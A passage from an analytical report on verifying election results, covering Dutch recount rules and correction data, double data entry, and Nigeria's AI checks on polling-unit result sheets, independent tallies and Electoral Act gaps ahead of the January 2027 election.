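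2. The next day, the municipal electoral committee checks the result sheets, recounts where necessary, enters the figures into software and publishes the sheets.
3. A central electoral committee checks the municipalities' work. In national elections this is the Electoral Council, or Kiesraad. If it suspects an error, it refers the polling unit back to the municipality, which investigates in a new public session.
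4. Anyone can report a suspected error up to 48 hours before the central committee's final session.
5. The central committee declares the result, at the earliest on the eighth day after the vote. The elected body then decides whether to accept it, and can order a recount of its own.

If officials correct a published sheet, they record the change in a separate document, the corrigendum, and publish that too.

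Unit 014 had 410 accredited voters and 407 ballots. This satisfies the Nigerian rule, because there are fewer ballots than voters. Under the Dutch rule, staff must either explain the three missing ballots or leave the municipal committee to recount. With local counting, the committee recounts both the voters' passes and the ballots. With central counting, the law requires it to recount only the passes, on the assumption that the committee's original count of the ballots was good enough.

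### Fewer differences, and some invented explanations

Count differences fell after the reform. The Kiesraad (2024) found 83 per 100,000 votes in the parliamentary election of November 2023, which is 39 per cent below the 2021 figure of 137 but only 24 per cent below the 2017 figure of 109.

The 2023 figure covers the differences that remained after two rounds of corrections, which earlier elections did not have, so it does not necessarily mean that polling staff counted better. About 8,700 differences remained among 10.5 million votes. The second round, which followed the Kiesraad's referrals, had removed at least 153. If it removed few more than that, nearly all the improvement came from more careful counting on election night or from the municipalities' own recounts.

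A difference with an explanation on the sheet doesn't trigger a compulsory recount, and municipal officials told Blom and colleagues that they suspected polling staff of inventing explanations to avoid one. The Kiesraad suspected the same. In June 2024, staff explained nearly six in ten differences in municipalities with local counting, where an unexplained difference means recounting all the ballots. In municipalities with central counting, where it means recounting only the passes, staff explained one in six.

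This pattern doesn't prove that anyone lied, because staff who count everything on the night may have a better chance of working out what went wrong. But the incentive to lie is obvious. Recounting a random sample of polling units with explained differences would show how often the explanations are correct.

Blom and colleagues suggest dropping the distinction and requiring a recount only above a certain margin, preferably a percentage of the votes. This seems right. Many municipalities think it excessive to recount over a single missing ballot, and one official said they used to recount only for differences of about five or more. A margin could also tempt an officer whose difference is just above it to change one figure to get below it. In the Netherlands, however, anyone who later recounted the passes and ballots would find the change.

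### Four polling units in Tilburg

The 2023 election exposed a gap in the rules. Four polling units in Tilburg, which used central counting, had unexplained differences of 16, 17, 18 and 24. The municipal committee had recounted the passes, as the law required. The Kiesraad noticed the differences but did not refer them back, because its check protocol set a limit (2 per cent of votes) only for explained differences. Large unexplained differences needed no further action after such a recount.

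The House of Representatives was not satisfied, and on a Friday evening it called its members to a sitting the next morning. Tilburg recounted the four units that Saturday, this time including the ballots, and the unexplained differences fell from 75 to 4. The parties' vote totals changed slightly, but no party gained or lost a seat. The Kiesraad declared a new result on Monday 4 December.

The assumption behind the law was therefore wrong, at least in Tilburg. A central count of the ballots can contain mistakes that recounting the passes cannot reveal. The Kiesraad asked for the law to say that municipal committees should also recount the ballots when a difference is unusually large. It also extended its own limit to all differences, explained or not.

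By June 2024 the limit was a difference of 2 per cent or at least 15 votes. The absolute number matters because an average polling unit had about 1,040 votes in 2023, and 2 per cent of that is 21. In a unit of that size, three of Tilburg's four differences would have fallen below a limit set only as a percentage.

The House had also used 15 as its guideline, but it had not announced this beforehand and did not order a recount in every place that exceeded it. Municipalities reasonably want to know such a limit before they count.

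### Which referrals found errors

In November 2023 the Kiesraad sent 246 referrals to 116 municipal committees, about a third of all such committees. Voters' reports prompted 147 of them. The other 99 were mainly because a committee had not recounted the votes when there was an unexplained difference, or had not recorded the recount properly. The Kiesraad also found 647 mistakes that didn't need a referral in the paperwork on unexplained differences.

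For the European election of June 2024, Blom and colleagues reproduce a Kiesraad analysis of how many wrongly counted votes each kind of referral put right:

| Reason for referral | Referrals | Votes corrected | Votes per referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates' votes may be swapped | 12 | 979 | 81.6 |
| Difference of 2 per cent or at least 15 | 5 | 55 | 11.0 |
| Voters could not find their own vote | 17 | 117 | 6.9 |
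| Unexplained difference, not recounted | 17 | 114 | 6.7 |
| Partly explained difference, not recounted | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Paper checks, units with no votes, other reports | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Sheet entered wrongly in the software | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| More than 3 per cent blank votes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 3 per cent invalid votes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | **1,284** | **18.3** |

The row for unexplained differences that nobody had recounted covers cases where officials skipped a prescribed check. Recounts would have corrected about seven votes per referral.

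The check for swapped candidates was new in 2024, and it produced three quarters of the corrections from about a sixth of the referrals. It compares each candidate's votes in a polling unit with their votes elsewhere. If one candidate on a party's list has fewer than expected and another has more, somebody may have written their results on each other's lines. A few candidates usually take most of the votes on a Dutch party list, so a swap involving one of them stands out. A swap in a close contest, like the one in unit 014, would be hard to spot this way.

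This is a statistical check, like the graphs in Bolivia, but it leads to a recount rather than an accusation. Even so, wrong flags became a nuisance in the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, when the Kiesraad analysed the results for the municipalities and told them about anything unusual. For *Evaluatie Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*, Mulder, Pilon and Schimmel (2026) held focus groups with officials from 50 municipalities. They report that many of the flags concerned candidates who had done unusually well in one village or neighbourhood because they lived there. Officials still found the analysis useful, and several said it had exposed real errors, but many did not understand that it was meant to help them and took a flag as a reprimand.

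There are some errors that none of these checks can detect. In Barneveld in 2026, a mistake in the register of cancelled voting passes meant that 83 people could in theory have voted twice. Anyone who did so would have added one pass and one ballot, so the second vote would not have caused a difference between the two counts.

### Voters who look for their own vote

A voter who chose an obscure candidate can check on the polling unit's result sheet whether that candidate has at least one vote. If the sheet shows zero, officials have lost a vote or put it in the wrong place.

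In November 2023 the Kiesraad received 225 such reports, sent 147 back to municipalities and got 107 corrections. (Blom and colleagues give 275 reports and 105 corrections for the same election.) Nearly three quarters of the referrals led to a correction, a far higher rate than most automated checks could achieve. Many of the other reports came from buildings with several polling units, where the voter had probably looked at the wrong sheet.

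The Kiesraad compares voters' reports of missing votes to a sample check. The reports are useful evidence of errors, but the sample is far from random. A voter can detect a missing vote only if nobody else in the unit chose the same candidate, and few voters check. The reports therefore can't show how many votes popular candidates lost to such errors.

Most corrections in either election did not change how many seats any party won. Count errors usually move votes between candidates of the same party, and in 2023 each seat represented about 69,550 votes. The main reason to make these corrections is that each voter is entitled to have their vote counted properly.

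### Typing each sheet twice

People type in the figures from the result sheets, and the software compares the entries and adds them up. It doesn't read handwriting. Municipalities have used a program called OSV2020, and since August 2025 the law has required them to use software that the Kiesraad supplies. On 18 March 2026, 14 municipalities with central counting tried Abacus, the intended successor to OSV2020.

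Abacus has three user roles. An administrator installs it and manages the accounts, typists copy the sheets exactly, and a coordinator helps when the program reports an error or a warning. Abacus shows these messages as soon as a typist has entered the figures, whereas OSV2020 showed them only at the end. Some municipalities gave their typists a list of error codes so that they could fix simple mistakes themselves.

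Two people enter every sheet, a method that the EU observers recommended for Honduras. If the two entries differ, Abacus requires both typists to start again, whereas OSV2020 let the coordinator choose which entry to keep. The pilot municipalities complained most about this change. They said that the mistake was often obvious and that retyping everything would take too long in elections with more parties and candidates.

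A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose a typist gets one figure in 1,000 wrong and a sheet has n figures. Ignoring the rare cases where both typists make the same mistake, the chance that the two entries match is

0.999^(2n)

For a sheet with 300 figures this is 55 per cent, so 45 per cent of sheets produce a mismatch. In about 15 per cent of those mismatches, both typists have made a mistake somewhere. Whichever entry the coordinator keeps will then be wrong, which is a good reason to abandon the old method. But under the Abacus rule the average sheet needs 1.8 rounds of typing, and a sheet with 600 figures needs 3.3. (Both numbers would be lower in practice, because the error messages catch some slips before the comparison.)

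It would be better for a third person to check only the differing figures against the paper. At this error rate, a 300-figure sheet would have an average of 0.6 of them.

The Kiesraad's *Evaluatieadvies gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (2026) reports no problems with Abacus during the pilot. The municipalities said they did not want to go back to OSV2020, which often crashed when producing its output. They did mention that Abacus opens an unexplained black window on the administrator's computer, and that closing it shuts the program down for everyone. The Kiesraad planned to decide in the autumn of 2026 whether to use Abacus more widely.

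User satisfaction is not evidence of accuracy. The Kiesraad could measure accuracy by giving typists a batch of sheets with known errors and counting how many of the errors go undetected.

Municipalities must also check some of the software's additions by hand, and many consider this a waste of time. The Kiesraad answers that they misunderstand the purpose, which is to make sure that the program on their own laptop agrees with the paper. Very little checking would be enough to catch a bug in the program itself. If a bug made 1 per cent of all totals wrong and each of the 342 municipalities checked one total at random, the chance of catching it would be 97 per cent (1 − 0.99^342). But checking one total per municipality would offer almost no protection against tampering with a single laptop, so the local check has to be larger than officials would like.

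### Cost, forms and tired officials

Municipalities' election costs rose by 79 per cent after inflation between 2014 and 2024. The new procedure contributed to the rise, as did central counting, more computing and better accounting for staff time, but nobody has worked out its share. The government added 3.3 million euros a year to municipal funding, or about 9,600 euros per municipality.

Blom and colleagues do not give the extra work in hours, but some of it comes from the transport rules. Ballots and result sheets must leave the polling unit separately, each with two people, so every unit needs at least four people. For the 10,046 units of 2023, that would mean more than 40,000 individual journeys. Some municipalities hire vans, and another sends two cars in convoy with one person in each, so that the drivers can watch each other.

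Recording a correction takes longer than making it. After a referral, officials using OSV2020 had to delete the unit's figures, enter the whole sheet twice again, print a new sheet and a corrigendum, and deliver them by hand. *Evaluatie Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (Mulder, Uyterlinde and colleagues, 2026) reports that one municipality had not realised this beforehand, so its second session ran long. Other municipalities disliked having to keep people and rooms available without knowing whether a referral would come. One referral was ready in the system in the evening but reached the municipality only late the next morning.

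As in Malawi, some of the discrepancies that officials spend the next day investigating come from the forms themselves. The Kiesraad redesigned the forms for March 2026, and officials found them clearer overall. But the sheet for local counting put each party's total before the candidates' votes that make it up, and one municipality blamed this for eight corrigenda. On another form, staff had to add A and B to get D, because C stood for a document that municipal elections don't use.

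Most municipalities are more worried about 17 March 2027, when they must run provincial and water board elections on the same day. The last such double election, in March 2023, was also the first under the new procedure. Staff in many polling units counted late into the night, and some stopped and finished the next day.

### When a municipality checks itself

In a national election, the Kiesraad checks the work of people it does not employ. In a municipal election, each municipality has a municipal committee and a central committee that is supposed to check its work, but the same project leader often supports both. An official from a small municipality told Mulder and colleagues that the distinction between the two committees didn't really exist there.

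The Kiesraad is right that the law separates the committees for a reason, but instructions alone won't produce more qualified people. Neighbouring municipalities could exchange staff, so that the people who support the central committee have not spent the previous day on the count they are checking. Staff from another municipality would also have less to lose by finding a mistake.

In March 2026, despite detailed rules, some municipalities held recounts that the wrong body had ordered, or held them only because the result was close. A central committee may order a full recount only if it seriously suspects errors that could affect the allocation of seats. The elected council needs no particular reason to order one, so municipalities could have recounted close results lawfully by asking the council to decide.

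### What would work elsewhere

Publishing each sheet with its corrections beside it costs little and requires no special trust in officials. Checking for swapped candidates also costs little, provided that somebody can re-examine the ballots. A country with weaker institutions could adopt both measures.

Recounting over a single missing ballot would be harder in some other countries. The Netherlands has about 10,000 polling units, short distances and ballots that officials can retrieve within a day. If Indonesia had referred units back at the 2023 Dutch rate, it would have had about 20,000 referrals in 2024. The tight schedule also depends on municipal staff wanting to finish. Dutch officials told Blom and colleagues that they recounted more often than the law required, partly out of professional pride, whereas party appointees in Honduras stretched 45-minute recounts to 12 hours.

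The practice of using voters' reports would also be harder to copy. With only three or four candidates for president, few voters would be the only one in their polling unit to choose a particular candidate. Voters who report a missing vote also have to tell officials how they voted, which is slightly embarrassing in Tilburg but could be dangerous where parties buy votes or threaten people.

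## Nigeria's AI checks before the January 2027 election

Nigerians will elect a president and a National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and the election commission (INEC) says AI tools are already checking its results for errors. The checks it has described mostly concern the result sheets from individual polling units. Nigeria publishes photographs of these sheets, as Dutch municipalities do, but it does not publish the sheets on which officials add up the figures. In Obio/Akpor in 2023, the biggest discrepancy was between the polling units' sheets and the total INEC declared.

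### Obio/Akpor in 2023

Obio/Akpor is a local government area in Rivers State, in southern Nigeria. After the presidential election of 25 February 2023, reporters from Premium Times spent weeks reading its result sheets on INEC's public portal, IReV, and adding up the votes by hand. allAfrica's *AI, Civic Tech Are Changing Nigeria's Election Result Tracking Landscape* (2026), a later article from the same newspaper, gives both sets of totals:

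| | Bola Tinubu (APC) | Peter Obi (Labour) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by INEC | 80,239 | 3,829 |
| Added up from 1,116 of the 1,211 polling units | 17,158 | 73,311 |

The 95 polling units outside the tally cannot explain the gap. Adding them could only raise Obi's total, which was already 19 times the declared figure. Nor had somebody simply swapped the two candidates, as happened in Geneva, because Obi would then have had at least 17,158 votes. Either the declared totals were badly wrong or the portal held false sheets on an enormous scale. The reporters did see apparent alterations on some sheets, but for INEC's figure to be right, nearly 70,000 of the votes recorded for Obi would have to be false. (The article says that the 1,116 units were 94.13 per cent of the total. They were 92.2 per cent.)

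The discrepancy affected who won the state. Obi was ahead in Rivers with 21 of its 23 local government areas counted, and Tinubu overtook him when INEC announced the last two, Obio/Akpor and Degema. The reporters published their tally in April. Software that could read a thousand sheets in an evening might have flagged the discrepancy while officials were still adding up the results.

### Software reads the sheets in Ekiti and Osun

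Nigerian organisations tried this in two elections for governor in 2026. Mundx Analytics, a civic technology company, takes each sheet from the portal, uses AI to read it, runs several validation checks and adds up the results. The company gave these figures for its work:

| | Ekiti | Osun |
|---|---|---|
| Polling units in the state | 2,445 | 3,763 |
| Sheets covered | 2,390 | 3,754 |
| Processed | 1,256 | 1,804 |
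| Flagged | 1,016 | 1,864 |
| Excluded | 107 | 39 |
| Read, queued or retried | 11 | 47 |
| Share of covered sheets flagged | 42.5% | 49.7% |

Mundx's founder, Martin Uwakwe, says the system flags "abnormalities", and the article describes the flagged units as those with blurry or mutilated sheets. A flag could therefore mean a bad photograph rather than figures that don't add up. With separate labels for the two problems, a reviewer would know whether to look for a better copy or for a mistake.

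Uwakwe describes a public review in which each result stays linked to its sheet so that people can inspect the source. This is a good feature, but volunteers will tend to look at polling units they know or care about, so clearing the 1,864 flags needs to be somebody's job.

Mundx also seems to have included the flagged sheets in its Osun total. The processed and flagged sheets together make up 97.7 per cent of the 3,754, the same share that the company says its tally covered. Honduras held such sheets back. Counting them is reasonable for an unofficial tally, because leaving out half the state could distort the result, but the total then depends on thousands of readings that the software marked as doubtful.

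Flagging half of all sheets also does little to narrow the search. If the software catches a share s of the altered sheets and flags a share q of all sheets, a flagged sheet is s/q times as likely to be altered as one picked at random. With q at 0.497, as in Osun, this ratio is at most about two, even if the software catches every altered sheet. The check on 10,000 invented sheets, which flagged about 11 per cent, had a ratio of eight. At the Osun rate, January's presidential election would produce about 88,000 flags from 176,846 polling units.

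Dataphyte, a data organisation, took a more promising approach in Osun. Its software read the sheets from INEC's portal as well as paper results that its own observers sent in. Dataphyte could therefore compare two records of the same polling unit, while Mundx relies entirely on what INEC uploads. Dataphyte's founder, Joshua Olufemi, describes the software mainly as a way to report results faster, but a count of the units where the two records disagreed would be more useful.

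### Fourteen polling units and 2 per cent of the vote

A third group, EveryVotes, collated 3,749 of Osun's 3,763 result sheets after the vote of 15 August 2026. It found the same winner as INEC and almost the same margin. INEC reported 511,067 votes for Ademola Adeleke, now of the Accord Party, and 444,814 for Bola Oyebamiji of the APC. EveryVotes' party totals were about 2 per cent lower, which it attributed to the 14 polling units missing from its data, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Osun Poll*.

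This explanation doesn't work. The two leading candidates had 955,881 votes between them, an average of 254 per polling unit, so 14 average units would hold about 3,600 votes, or 0.37 per cent of that total. For 14 units to account for 2 per cent, or 19,100 votes, they would need to average 1,366 votes each, but an average unit in Osun had only 622 registered voters.

Something else must therefore have removed about 15,600 votes from the tally. EveryVotes reports that handwriting and clerical errors were common, so its readings may have missed digits, as Indonesia's software did in Banda Masen. Leaving about 60 illegible sheets blank would also explain the gap. The margin is almost identical, which suggests that the missing votes belonged to both candidates in similar proportions. Officials could in theory have added those votes during collation, but this would have done little to help either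 candidate. Even if all 15,600 were false votes for Adeleke, he would still have won by more than 50,000, so EveryVotes is right that the gap didn't change the winner, although its explanation for the gap is wrong.

EveryVotes' most worrying finding is that the numbers of accredited voters written on the sheets differ from INEC's official total by about 4 per cent. It concludes that the paper and electronic records do not fully reconcile. INEC's total was 1,010,684, so the gap is about 40,000 people, or 1.7 per cent of registered voters. EveryVotes separately says that its turnout estimate is about two percentage points too high because it misread some figures as larger than they were. These look like the same gap. If so, most of the apparent conflict between the paper and INEC's devices came from those misreadings.

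A few such errors would be enough. Reading a stray mark in front of 269 as a 1 turns it into 1,269, and 40 mistakes like that would add 40,000 accredited voters. Checking each figure against the number of registered voters would catch most of them. EveryVotes deserves credit for publishing the limits of its review, because nobody could have worked this out otherwise.

The review also found that the portal held duplicate sheets for six polling units and did not show which upload was current. Six units are too few to matter in Osun, but a program that copied every upload would count them twice, as happened on a much larger scale in the Philippines. EveryVotes wants INEC to publish the results as data with a time and version number for each upload, which would also show when officials had replaced a sheet.

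### A sample that did not need the portal

The civic group Yiaga Africa had placed observers at 300 polling units in Osun and received results from 289. They reported what officials announced on the spot, so the estimate did not depend on INEC's photographs or anybody's reading of them. allAfrica gives Yiaga's ranges:

| | Yiaga's estimate | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | 50.3% to 54.0% | 51.9% |
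| APC | 43.0% to 46.8% | 45.2% |
| African Democratic Congress | 1.4% to 2.1% | 1.7% |

The two main parties' ranges do not overlap, which is strong evidence that the polling units' results favoured Adeleke. In Obio/Akpor, the gap between the two candidates on the sheets differed from the declared gap by 132,563 votes. A change that large would be more than 13 percentage points in Osun and would have stood out immediately. But if a collation officer had moved 10,000 votes from the APC to Accord, both official shares would probably still have fallen within the ranges.

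A complete tally like EveryVotes' can find smaller changes and show where they happened, if the uploaded sheets are genuine. Yiaga's sample tests that assumption for the state as a whole, and in Osun the two methods agreed.

Both depend on people releasing the results. Yiaga reported that uploads to the portal stalled at 8:48 p.m., with results from 3,292 polling units uploaded, and did not resume until about 11:50 p.m. During those three hours, anyone following the count on the portal could not see results from an eighth of the state's polling units.

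### What INEC has said about its own AI

INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, told a conference of editors on 24 September 2026 that INEC had begun using AI to scan result records for discrepancies and administrative errors "before final validation", as Addeh reports in *At Editors' Conference, Amupitan Says INEC Deploying AI to Detect Result Errors*. He said every automated check would remain subject to human auditing and legal verification. He also said the governance framework rested on human oversight, transparency and accountability, data protection, cybersecurity and public trust.

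These are presumably the five pillars that Amupitan mentioned on 6 October, when, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, he said INEC had integrated "automated AI auditing tools" into its verification of results under a five-pillar framework with mandatory human oversight. He also said INEC was still finalising the policy.

On 14 October Amupitan promised that INEC would never fully automate collation, accreditation or any other critical decision. He also said AI "could" run parallel audits of uploaded result sheets, looking for mathematical inconsistencies, unusual patterns of entries and poor images, and staff would then review what it flagged (Ajayi, 2026). It is unclear from this whether the statistical checks are already running or are only an idea. They also need more explanation than the arithmetic ones, because an unusual pattern may have an innocent cause, as in Bolivia.

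In the same speech, Amupitan said any AI tool must pass rigorous audits for explainability, fairness and security before INEC deploys it. If INEC followed that rule, audits of the tools he described in September should already exist. INEC should publish them before the January election.

None of these statements names the tools or their supplier, gives an error rate, or explains who will review the flags and how many reviewers there will be. The Rio Times' *Nigeria's Election Body Cites AI Unit* (2026) reports that INEC has not published the AI unit's budget, head or staff numbers either. (The outlet's automated newsroom produced that article, so it is weaker evidence than the reported speeches.)

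An error rate would be the most useful of these, and INEC could measure it fairly cheaply because it already has thousands of photographed sheets from Osun. Two people could independently type the figures from a random sample of 1,000 sheets, resolve any differences, and compare the results with the software's. INEC could then publish how many correct sheets the software flagged and how many errors it missed.

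### A warning or a block?

The fullest account of the checks came on 17 November from Lawrence Bayode, INEC's director of information technology. allAfrica's *INEC Proposes Code to Regulate Independent Result Tabulation* (2026) describes the process:

1. The presiding officer completes and signs the paper result sheet, Form EC8A, then photographs it with the BVAS, the device that accredits voters.
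2. The officer types the figures into an electronic copy of the form on the same device.
3. Software rejects unclear photographs and checks that the sheet belongs to the right polling unit.
4. It compares the typed figures with those on the paper, compares the number of accredited voters with the device's own count, and checks the arithmetic of the valid votes.
5. If something disagrees, the officer must resolve it before the result goes to the portal.

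Bayode gave the example of a sheet that recorded 120 votes where the officer had typed 119. He acknowledged that the software could misread unclear handwriting. In that case, the officer could verify the flagged figure and proceed.

Victoria Eta-Messi, INEC's director of voter education, gave a stricter account on 26 November. In allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026), she said the system "will block you if your entries are not correct". She said it would let officials correct genuine mistakes, and that anyone "trying to be mischievous" would not get away with it. She didn't say whether an officer could overrule the software when it is wrong.

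The difference could affect tens of thousands of polling units. Suppose the software reads 99 per cent of handwritten numbers correctly, which is probably better than Indonesia's did, and each sheet has 20 of them. If errors are independent, it will misread at least one number on 18 per cent of sheets (1 − 0.99²⁰), producing about 32,000 wrong flags in the presidential contest. Blocking every flagged upload would keep these good results off the portal, but letting officers overrule the device would also let dishonest officers overrule it when a flag is correct.

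Bayode's version is better, as long as the device records the original entries, the software's reading and the officer's decision, and the portal displays all three. Otherwise, nobody could later tell a sensible override from a suspicious one. A strict block could also encourage officers to alter figures. When Malawi's software rejected sheets with arithmetic errors, officers changed the figures until the sheets balanced.

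Neither version would catch every wrong result. If an officer writes false figures neatly on the paper and types the same figures into the device, the result passes the comparison. So does the result from unit 014, where the officer accidentally swapped the two leading candidates' votes.

The check also works only if the officer types in the results. INEC already used the electronic form in Osun, where officers had transferred the results to it in 87 per cent of the polling units that Yiaga observed. If the remaining 13 per cent is typical of the country, about 23,000 units would have no typed figures to compare in January.

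### The mock election of 28 November

INEC tested the system in a nationwide mock election on 28 November, with dummy ballots and invented parties. Yiaga observed 300 of the polling units. Nigerian Tribune's *Yiaga Africa questions INEC's preparedness as BVAS glitches, others mar mock election* reports that the devices worked well in most of them, but that some of the new safeguards prevented officers from scanning and uploading sheets when the software found differences between the sheet and the device's configuration. Eboesomi (2026), in *Yiaga flags BVAS malfunctions, 47-ward gap in INEC's mock election exercise*, reports that some devices still failed after repeated attempts.

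In a real election, result sheets could easily fail to match a device's configuration. Days before the Osun vote, a court ordered INEC to add another party, and INEC had to reprint the ballots and result sheets. If that happened again and some devices still had the old list of parties, the software could reject genuine sheets across a whole state. INEC needs a way to switch off a faulty check quickly, and rules on who may do so.

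Eta-Messi had said the mock election would show whether INEC's systems could handle data on a national scale. She blamed the volume of data for INEC's failure to upload the 2023 presidential results on time. Inibehe Effiong, a lawyer at the same event, did not accept that explanation. INEC planned the mock election for 17,676 polling units, a tenth of the national total, and in January each unit will have results for the National Assembly as well as the presidency. Unless INEC also simulated the rest of the load, the mock election could not show whether its systems could handle that much data.

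Yiaga also saw officers connect the devices through their own mobile phones. Its observers found results on the portal before voting was due to end at 2:30 p.m., and it asked INEC to make the portal reject such uploads. This is a rare case where a strict block seems right, because no polling unit should have a result before the poll closes.

### What the Electoral Act requires

Under Section 60(3) of the Electoral Act 2026, the presiding officer must send the result to the portal electronically after signing and stamping the paper sheet. If a "communication failure" makes this impossible, the paper sheet is the primary source for collation and for declaring the result. An officer who wilfully breaks the rules in this section faces a fine of at least 500,000 naira, at least six months in prison, or both.

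The Act does not define a communication failure. Collins Okeke and Jesujoba Tosu, lawyers at Olisa Agbakoba Legal, point out that it also sets no deadline for transmission and doesn't require an officer to document the failure. A candidate who thinks an officer invented a network problem would still have to prove it. The lawyers want INEC to specify in its rules what counts as a failure, what the officer must record and who verifies it.

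It is also unclear how the Act treats a device that blocks the upload of a result sheet. The network may be working perfectly, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a communication failure. If it doesn't, the officer has not transmitted the result as the Act requires, and the exception does not clearly apply. When an accreditation device fails and INEC sends no replacement, the Act requires officials to cancel the election in that unit, and to hold another within 24 hours if it could substantially affect the final result. The Act has no such rule for a device that accredits voters properly and then rejects the result.

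If there is a dispute at collation, Section 62 tells the collation officer to use four records:

- the original result sheet
- the accreditation device itself
- the accreditation figures transmitted from the unit
- the votes transmitted from the unit

If these show that the result is wrong, the officer must collate it again and announce a new one. Intentionally announcing a false result carries at least ten years in prison. But the Act doesn't specify which record prevails when the four disagree, and PLAC warns that different officers may apply the standards unevenly.

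Section 65 gives INEC seven days to review a result after it is declared. The 2022 Act allowed a review if the declaration was involuntary or broke the law, regulations, guidelines or manual. Now INEC needs a report from its own officials and must be satisfied that somebody made the declaration under duress, or knowingly and wilfully broke the collation procedure. PLAC's *INEC's Power to Review Election Results Under Section 65* (2026) notes that the Act does not set out what happens next. INEC can presumably set the declaration aside, order a new collation and issue a corrected result, but those powers are only implied.

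INEC's regulations could fill some of these gaps. Kwen reported for Leadership that Yiaga was still asking for them 25 days before the Ekiti election, partly because they were supposed to settle what happens when communication fails. INEC has since issued its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026). However, *Group seeks gazzetting of INEC election regulations* (Daniel, 2026) reports that the observer group KDI said on 4 August there was still no gazetted version. Section 70 of the Act requires INEC to publish its guidelines for recording the poll in the gazette, so a losing candidate could use the omission to challenge the guidelines.

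### One flagged polling unit

Suppose that in unit 014, candidate X won 187 votes, Y won 143 and Z won 62. The presiding officer writes and types these figures correctly, but the software reads 187 as 137 and flags the sheet. Under Bayode's account, the officer would look again, confirm the 187 and upload the result. The Act does not require the officer to show the flag to the party agents or to record the decision.

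According to Eta-Messi's account, the device might refuse to continue. A recount would only confirm the 187. Rewriting the figure more clearly might satisfy the software, but the officer and agents have already signed the sheet and the agents have their copies. The Act has no procedure for correcting a signed sheet on the grounds that a machine could not read it.

The officer then takes the untransmitted paper sheet to the ward collation centre. If somebody changes it on the way to show 137 votes for X and 193 for Y, the total is still 392, and the collation officer has no transmitted votes to compare it with. The device can confirm that there were 410 accredited voters, but not how they voted. The agents' copies would expose the change, but they are not among the four records that the Act requires the collation officer to use. So a wrong flag on a correct sheet would have removed the record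 that the collation officer could have used to detect a later forgery.

It is also unclear whether a flag by itself starts the dispute procedure. Section 62 applies "where during collation of results, there is a dispute", but doesn't specify who can raise one. A party agent almost certainly can. If the software flags a sheet that no agent contests, the collation officer still has the general duty to verify it, but the Act does not clearly require an examination of all four records.

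If X loses the ward because of the forgery, Section 65 might help, but only if an INEC official reports the problem in time and the collation officer knew about it. A collation officer who accepted the altered sheet in good faith would not have broken the procedure wilfully, so X would have to go to a tribunal.

An apparent over-vote would be more dangerous. If unit 014 used two devices and the software compared the sheet with only the first, there would again seem to be 177 ballots too many. The presiding officer might take the flag as proof of over-voting and cancel the result. A mistaken cancellation made in good faith fits neither of the grounds for review in Section 65, so the voters would depend on INEC ordering a new poll.

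The Rio Times reports that INEC is cutting the maximum number of voters per device from 1,250 to 850 to shorten queues, so more polling units may need two devices in 2027. INEC should say publicly whether its software adds the counts from all the devices in a unit before it checks for over-voting.

### Totals the public cannot check

None of these checks would have addressed the discrepancy in Obio/Akpor, where the uploaded polling-unit sheets showed Obi with a large lead. People needed the ward and local government sheets to find out where the figures changed. On 17 November Bayode said INEC would not publish those sheets, or the state ones, on the portal in 2027. "We have not built the system; we have not tested the system," he said, according to allAfrica.

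Party agents who attend collation should get copies, and the Act lets anyone buy a certified copy of a result from INEC's electronic register. But Section 74 gives INEC's state offices 14 days after payment to supply certified documents, twice as long as the period for reviewing a declaration.

Outside groups can still add up the polling-unit sheets and compare their total with the declared one. On 6 October, Amupitan warned the media against declaring "privately collated results". In November, Bayode proposed a code of conduct for independent tallies. Bayode accepted that observers, parties and journalists may verify results, as long as they don't present their figures as official.

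The Act is less clear. Section 124(4) provides four years in prison for anyone who publishes a result they know is false, or one "at variance with the signed certificate of return". Read literally, the second part could cover an honest tally like the one from Obio/Akpor, which differed from the official result. A court might well decide that both parts apply only to publishers who know the figures are false. But a small newsroom may not want to risk prosecution to find out, so the code should state that a clearly labelled sum of INEC's own sheets is not a declaration.

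INEC could do this comparison itself without any AI. Once presiding officers have typed in their figures, a simple program can add them up for each ward and compare the sum with the collation officer's total before anyone declares a result. INEC could also publish the evidence without a new portal by photographing the presidential collation sheets from all 774 local government areas and putting them on its ordinary website.

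## Which kinds of human review catch which errors

INEC says people will review whatever its software flags, but it has not said what they will look at. A reviewer who rereads the photograph of a result sheet can catch a misread digit, but somebody has to open the ballot box to catch a miscount. Reviewers who see the software's figure first also tend to miss some of its mistakes.

### Five kinds of review

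| Review | Errors it catches | Errors it cannot catch | Who can do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the image | Misread digits, figures in the wrong row | Anything already wrong on the sheet when somebody photographed it | Election staff, or the public if the images are online | One to ten minutes per sheet |
| Double blind entry | The same errors, more reliably | The same, plus handwriting that misleads both typists | Two typists, and a third person to settle mismatches | A few minutes per typist per sheet |
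| Comparison with the original sheet and the parties' copies | Altered or wrong images, sheets that somebody changed on the road | Errors made before the agents got their copies | Election staff with agents from rival parties | A few minutes per sheet, once the paper arrives |
| Recount of the ballots | Miscounts, swapped candidates, false figures on every copy | Stuffed ballots, or ballots that somebody replaced after the count | Officials, with party agents watching | 45 minutes per unit in the Honduran plan, plus fetching the ballots |
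| Random sample, flagged or not | Errors that no flag found, if the sample goes back to the paper or the ballots | Most individual errors outside the sample | An outside auditor, with the parties watching | Several days |

If software reads candidate X's 187 votes in unit 014 as 137, rereading the photograph is enough to catch the error. If a forger changes the paper before anyone photographs it, the photograph will be wrong too, and only the agents' copies or the ballots will show the change. Matching copies from rival parties are much better evidence than several from one party, since rival agents have no common reason to invent the same figure. If the presiding officer swapped the two candidates' results, catching the error requires a recount of the ballots, but a recount cannot expose extra ballots slipped into the box.

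The slower reviews also depend on paper that must be transported. PPCRV's volunteers in the Philippines needed 38 days to compare 61,482 printed returns. A recount needs sealed ballots stored nearby, as in the Netherlands, and people who want it completed, which was not assured in Honduras.

### Does typing everything twice work?

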